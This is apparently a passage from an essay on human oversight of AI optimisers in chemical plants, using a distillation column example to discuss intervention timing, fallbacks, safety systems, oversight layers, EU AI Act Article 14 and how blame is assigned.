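Sterz and colleagues write that overseers can meet the second condition while unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, as long as they know enough to achieve their aim. The operator who raises the setpoint to 122 °C meets it without knowing which of the three possible causes is responsible. On this definition, intervening in a cross-component failure doesn't always require all the specialist knowledge. A defender of the argument could choose a stricter definition, but would then have to explain why keeping bad product from customers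 isn't meaningful.

People can also fail to meet the other conditions. During the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators had too little causal power, because they could disconnect few customers remotely. At Texas City, the board operator had worked 29 consecutive 12-hour shifts, which raises doubts about self-control. A stop button that doesn't work is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", because it gives the operator no power, but a working button is a real option even if pressing it halts production for a day.

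Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a bad output stand because they can't explain their objection. In a plant, such a requirement would discourage operators from acting before they have a diagnosis. Managers therefore have to accept "the readings disagreed and I couldn't tell why" as a good enough reason to switch off an optimiser.

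Dull work can weaken people's motivation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four small groups from psychology and computer science checked an AI program's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Grading is very different from running a column, but an operator who had to approve every small setpoint change might feel much the same.

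### What each action requires a person to know

The table lists five ways to intervene at the column, starting with the one that needs the least knowledge of the learned model.

| Action | Example | What the person has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Shut off the steam and the feed | That the column may be unsafe, and how to shut it down safely |
| Switch to the fallback | Turn off the optimiser and hold the reading at 120 °C | That the optimiser is suspect and the fallback doesn't depend on the same fault |
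| Limit the model's range | Forbid setpoints below 119 °C | Which temperatures are acceptable, and what the limit costs in steam |
| Override one output | Use the laboratory's 1.3 per cent instead of the estimated 1.0 | That this estimate is wrong, and a better value |
| Correct the model | Refit the estimator's line | The cause of the error, the training records and how to test the new version |

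Only correcting the model takes design knowledge. Stopping the column mostly takes operating knowledge. The other three actions take some diagnostic knowledge, or evidence such as a laboratory result, but none requires tracing the fault to its origin first.

An engineer can limit the model's range in advance, when there is time to think. The cement system Petuum built and the butadiene plant at Yokkaichi both have such limits. But a limit may only reduce the harm. If the thermometer reads 3 °C too high, a minimum setpoint of 119 °C keeps the column at 116 °C instead of 115 °C, and the impurity at 1.4 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent.

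### A time budget

The order of an operator's actions can matter more than how well they understand the system. Suppose a software fault freezes the column's impurity estimate at 1.0 per cent. The optimiser keeps lowering the setpoint because the estimate never reaches the limit of 1.2 per cent. After 20 minutes, impure product reaches a customer's pipeline.

The operator notices the falling setpoint after 4 minutes. Diagnosing the fault would take 25 minutes, and a specialist would need 40 minutes to arrive. Switching to the fallback takes 3 minutes, including the time the column needs to recover.

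| What the operator does after noticing | When the fallback is working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses, then switches | 4 + 25 + 3 = 32 minutes | 12 minutes too late |
| Waits for a specialist, then switches | 4 + 40 + 3 = 47 minutes | 27 minutes too late |
| Switches, then diagnoses | 4 + 3 = 7 minutes | 13 minutes to spare |

Turning off the optimiser before diagnosing the fault works whether the cause is a frozen input, a programming error or a wrong limit in its settings. This delays the diagnosis by only three minutes, from 29 to 32. It also changes the readings, so the investigator may need the plant's stored record to see what was happening before.

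The operator could spend up to 13 minutes looking for the cause and still switch in time. But in a real fault, the operator knows only when the trouble became visible, which may be after it began. A sensible procedure would therefore set a much shorter limit, such as switching within five minutes unless the cause is already clear.

The plan fails if detection is too slow. An operator who notices after 18 minutes will finish switching after 21, one minute too late. It also fails if an operator who rarely practises takes 17 minutes to switch. If harm followed within two minutes, even a practised operator would be too late, so the plant would need automatic protection.

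### When the fallback fails too

A fallback can rely on the same component that has failed. If the thermometer reads 3 °C too high, turning off the optimiser and holding the reading at 120 °C leaves the column at 117 °C. Manual control is no better if the operator adjusts the valve to match the same reading. The table compares several fallbacks for this fault and for a colder feed, which lowers d from 40 to 36.

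| Fallback | Thermometer reads 3 °C high | Feed is colder |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic control at a reading of 120 °C | 117 °C, 1.3% impurity | 120 °C, 1.0% |
| Manual control at a reading of 120 °C | 117 °C, 1.3% | 120 °C, 1.0%, if the operator keeps up |
| Valve fixed at 40% | 120 °C, 1.0% | 116 °C, 1.4% |
| Automatic control at a reading of 122 °C | 119 °C, 1.1% | 122 °C, 0.8% |

Holding the valve in one position avoids the thermometer problem because the valve no longer depends on the reading, but it also means the valve can't respond to a colder feed. The higher setpoint handles both problems by using more steam. However, if the thermometer read 5 °C high, the higher setpoint would also fail, because the column would settle at 117 °C, which is too low. An engineer choosing a fallback therefore has to decide which faults it should cover and estimate how large they might be.

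Stopping the column has its own hazards. If the operator shuts off the steam but leaves the feed running, liquid collects at the bottom. Every shutdown also leads to a restart, and the Texas City explosion happened during a restart. Leaving a process running can be just as dangerous, as the accidents at the English reactor and Milford Haven showed.

An operator needs a stopping procedure that was designed and tested before an emergency. Designing it may take several specialists, but using it takes much less knowledge, so the operator can act without waiting for them to arrive.

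### Independent safety systems

Some hazards develop too quickly for any operator to respond. An independent safety system, which engineers often call a safety instrumented system, handles these hazards with its own sensor, logic and means of stopping the process.

Suppose the column's thermometer sticks at 119 °C. The controller calculates a constant shortfall of 1 °C, so integral action keeps opening the steam valve. With d at 40, the column would settle at 135 °C with the valve 47.5 per cent open, and at 240 °C with the valve fully open, if the simple equation still held. A safety system with a second thermometer could close a separate steam valve at 135 °C, whether the cause was a stuck thermometer, a bad controller or a learned model.

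The separation is essential because if the safety system used the stuck thermometer, it would also read 119 °C and do nothing. Even two thermometers can fail together, for example if a technician calibrates both with the same faulty instrument.

A safety system can also fail without anyone noticing, because it may go years without being needed. The jammed high-level alarm at Texas City was one such hidden fault. Suppose a system has a 2 per cent chance each year of developing a hidden fault. If the system is tested every year, a fault stays hidden for six months on average, so the system is out of action about 1 per cent of the time. Testing it only every five years raises this to about 5 per cent.

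A safety system protects only against the hazards its designers chose to cover. A column at 117 °C that makes product with 1.3 per cent impurity is well below the 135 °C limit, so the system does nothing. It also does not respond to deposits that build up over a year or to an optimiser that wastes steam. An engineer could set the system to shut down the column at 118 °C, but it would then stop production for minor disturbances and cause more restarts. People have to find slow losses of quality by other means, such as regular laboratory samples.

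### Temporary interventions

Operators have many options between stopping a process and letting it run. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) focuses on temporary changes after which the automation takes over again. It sorts interventions into six levels by how much mental effort they need.

| Level | Type of intervention | Example at the column |
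|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause the automation | Turn off the optimiser for two hours while the laboratory tests a sample |
| 2 | Take detailed control for a while | Move the steam valve by hand |
| 3 | Temporarily change data, a limit or a rule | Lower the optimiser's impurity limit from 1.2 to 1.0 per cent for one shift |
| 4 | Change something to see what happens | Raise the setpoint by 2 °C and check whether the impurity falls by 0.2 points |
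| 5 | Arrange a change for a future period | Set a lower impurity limit for next week, when a new feed arrives |
| 6 | Change several connected processes | Adjust the steam and the cooling at the top together |

Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory about planning, not from experiments. The ranking is plausible for a pause, which only requires deciding when to resume. It is less convincing for manual control, which he places at level 2 partly because people can rely on existing routines. Operators who have spent years watching a learned model may have lost those routines.

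He recommends that an intervention end automatically, because people forget to restore the normal setting. Truck drivers, for example, sometimes switch off an automatic braking system near motorway entrances and forget to turn it back on. The grid analyst who went to lunch before the 2003 blackout made the same kind of mistake.

Restarting the optimiser automatically after the two-hour pause would be risky at the column. If the thermometer still reads 3 °C too high, the optimiser will lower the setpoint again and spoil more product. A reminder that requires a response from the operator would be safer, because it keeps people from forgetting the optimiser but doesn't restart it before somebody has checked the thermometer.

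Herrmann also argues that people should not have to keep making the same correction. If operators pause the optimiser every cold night, an engineer should change the optimiser. This requires someone to record the pauses and someone else to read the record.

### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide this work into layers. People in the real-time layer watch the running system and act before harm occurs. Those in the systemic layer look for patterns over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign the AI. People in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. People in different layers have to exchange information, and one person may work in more than one layer.

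The column might divide the work as follows.

| Layer | Person | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Control-room operator | Readings, alarms and laboratory results | Turn off the optimiser, change the setpoint or shut down the column |
| Systemic | Owner of the estimator | Differences between estimates and samples, calibration records and operator interventions | Order a thermometer check, limit the optimiser's range or refit the line |
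| Compliance | Site safety and quality manager | Incident reports, approvals and training records | Ban the optimiser until somebody has fixed and tested it |

They also need rules for handing a problem on:

1. If a sample and the estimate differ by 0.2 percentage points or more, the operator turns off the optimiser, raises the setpoint to 122 °C and calls the estimator's owner.
2. The owner has a technician compare the thermometer with a calibrated one before anyone changes the estimator.
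3. If the cause is still unknown after three days, or if bad product has left the site, the safety and quality manager decides whether the optimiser may run again.

The first rule would catch the biased thermometer even with the optimiser off, because the sample shows 1.3 per cent and the estimate is 1.0. The second would stop staff from adding 0.3 to the estimator, which would hide the fault. The operator can follow both rules without knowing which component has failed.

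Each rule names one person because two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other, as Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their framework to hiring. One layer also has to alert another, which FirstEnergy's computer staff failed to do when the alarm server stopped.

Evidence for the framework is limited so far. Its designers applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not to a process plant. They found that it exposed unclear responsibilities, but did not measure whether it prevented accidents.

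### What laws and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the main European rule on human oversight, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use (European Commission, *Article 14*), but it doesn't require one person to understand a whole plant. The wording, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to "natural persons" in the plural. The system must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its "relevant capacities and limitations" and to detect unexpected behaviour.

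Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to disregard an output and bring the system to a safe stop. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Article 14 also requires them to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. A separate article of the regulation requires companies that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

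These requirements resemble the conditions Sterz and colleagues propose, but they concern the AI system, not the plant around it. An overseer could understand the column's estimator perfectly and still not know that the thermometer was wrong. Detecting "unexpected performance" might lead the overseer to the thermometer, but only if the overseer had another measurement to compare it with.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. AI in products covered by other EU safety laws must comply from 2 August 2028. A model of a type already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly.

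Even then, much of the column's software may fall outside Article 14. Under the amended Act, a program used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An optimiser that can only spoil the product would probably fall outside the rules, but one that could overheat the column might not. To tell which applies, somebody has to work out how the optimiser's errors would affect the rest of the plant.

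The Act's rule on AI training covers a wider range of systems. Companies must take steps to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but under the 2026 amendment they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The rule therefore doesn't require one person to understand everything.

The amendments mean that AI safety components in machines no longer fall directly under Article 14. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. At a plant, it would cover equipment such as pumps and compressors. The column is a vessel with few moving parts, so EU rules on pressure equipment may be more relevant to it.

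In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that this leaves a gap, because the Machinery Regulation currently has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act. That is a fair concern about subjects such as the quality of training data, but the regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply in the meantime, as the French organisation EUROGIP points out. The Machinery Regulation, officially *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), also requires that people can always correct a machine with self-evolving control software to keep it safe.

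The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, from CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies, is not legally binding. It recommends keeping people involved in important decisions, making sure that an AI system can fail without disrupting critical operations, and not letting large language models make safety decisions. Like the European rules, it calls for people who can step in, but it doesn't require any one of them to know how every component works.

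### Who should take the blame

A rule that puts a person in charge can also make that person easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the operator may absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the companies behind it.

Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they could affect it, knew enough and had control over their own actions. Before the laboratory reports a problem, the column's operator has no way of knowing that the thermometer is wrong, so it would be unfair to blame the operator for the impure product. Once the report arrives, the operator is responsible for acting on it. The maintenance manager may share responsibility if the thermometer was overdue for calibration.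 Legal responsibility can follow different rules.

People's sense of responsibility also depends on having a choice. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, but an AI system limited some participants to four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

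Participants with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Having only one option also led to better decisions in the earlier emergencies, because the AI always kept the correct action available. Participants could reject every option, but they did so in less than 2 per cent of decisions.

This online simulation measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. It still suggests a problem with asking an operator only to approve an AI system's single recommendation. The operator may add little to safety and feel little responsibility, yet still be the person investigators question after an accident. Participants given one option felt less responsible, but they didn't hold the system's developer more responsible.

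The trade union confederation argues that responsibility should stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology. This is reasonable for faults that a worker can't detect or prevent. But spreading responsibility among many people can mean that nobody acts in time, as in the 2003 blackout. In the 20-minute example, there isn't enough time to discuss who should turn off the optimiser.

It therefore makes sense for one operator to be accountable for that decision, but not for everything that led to it. A named manager should be accountable for whether the fallback works and whether operators have practised using it. The manager should also make sure nobody punishes an operator for a cautious shutdown that later proves unnecessary.
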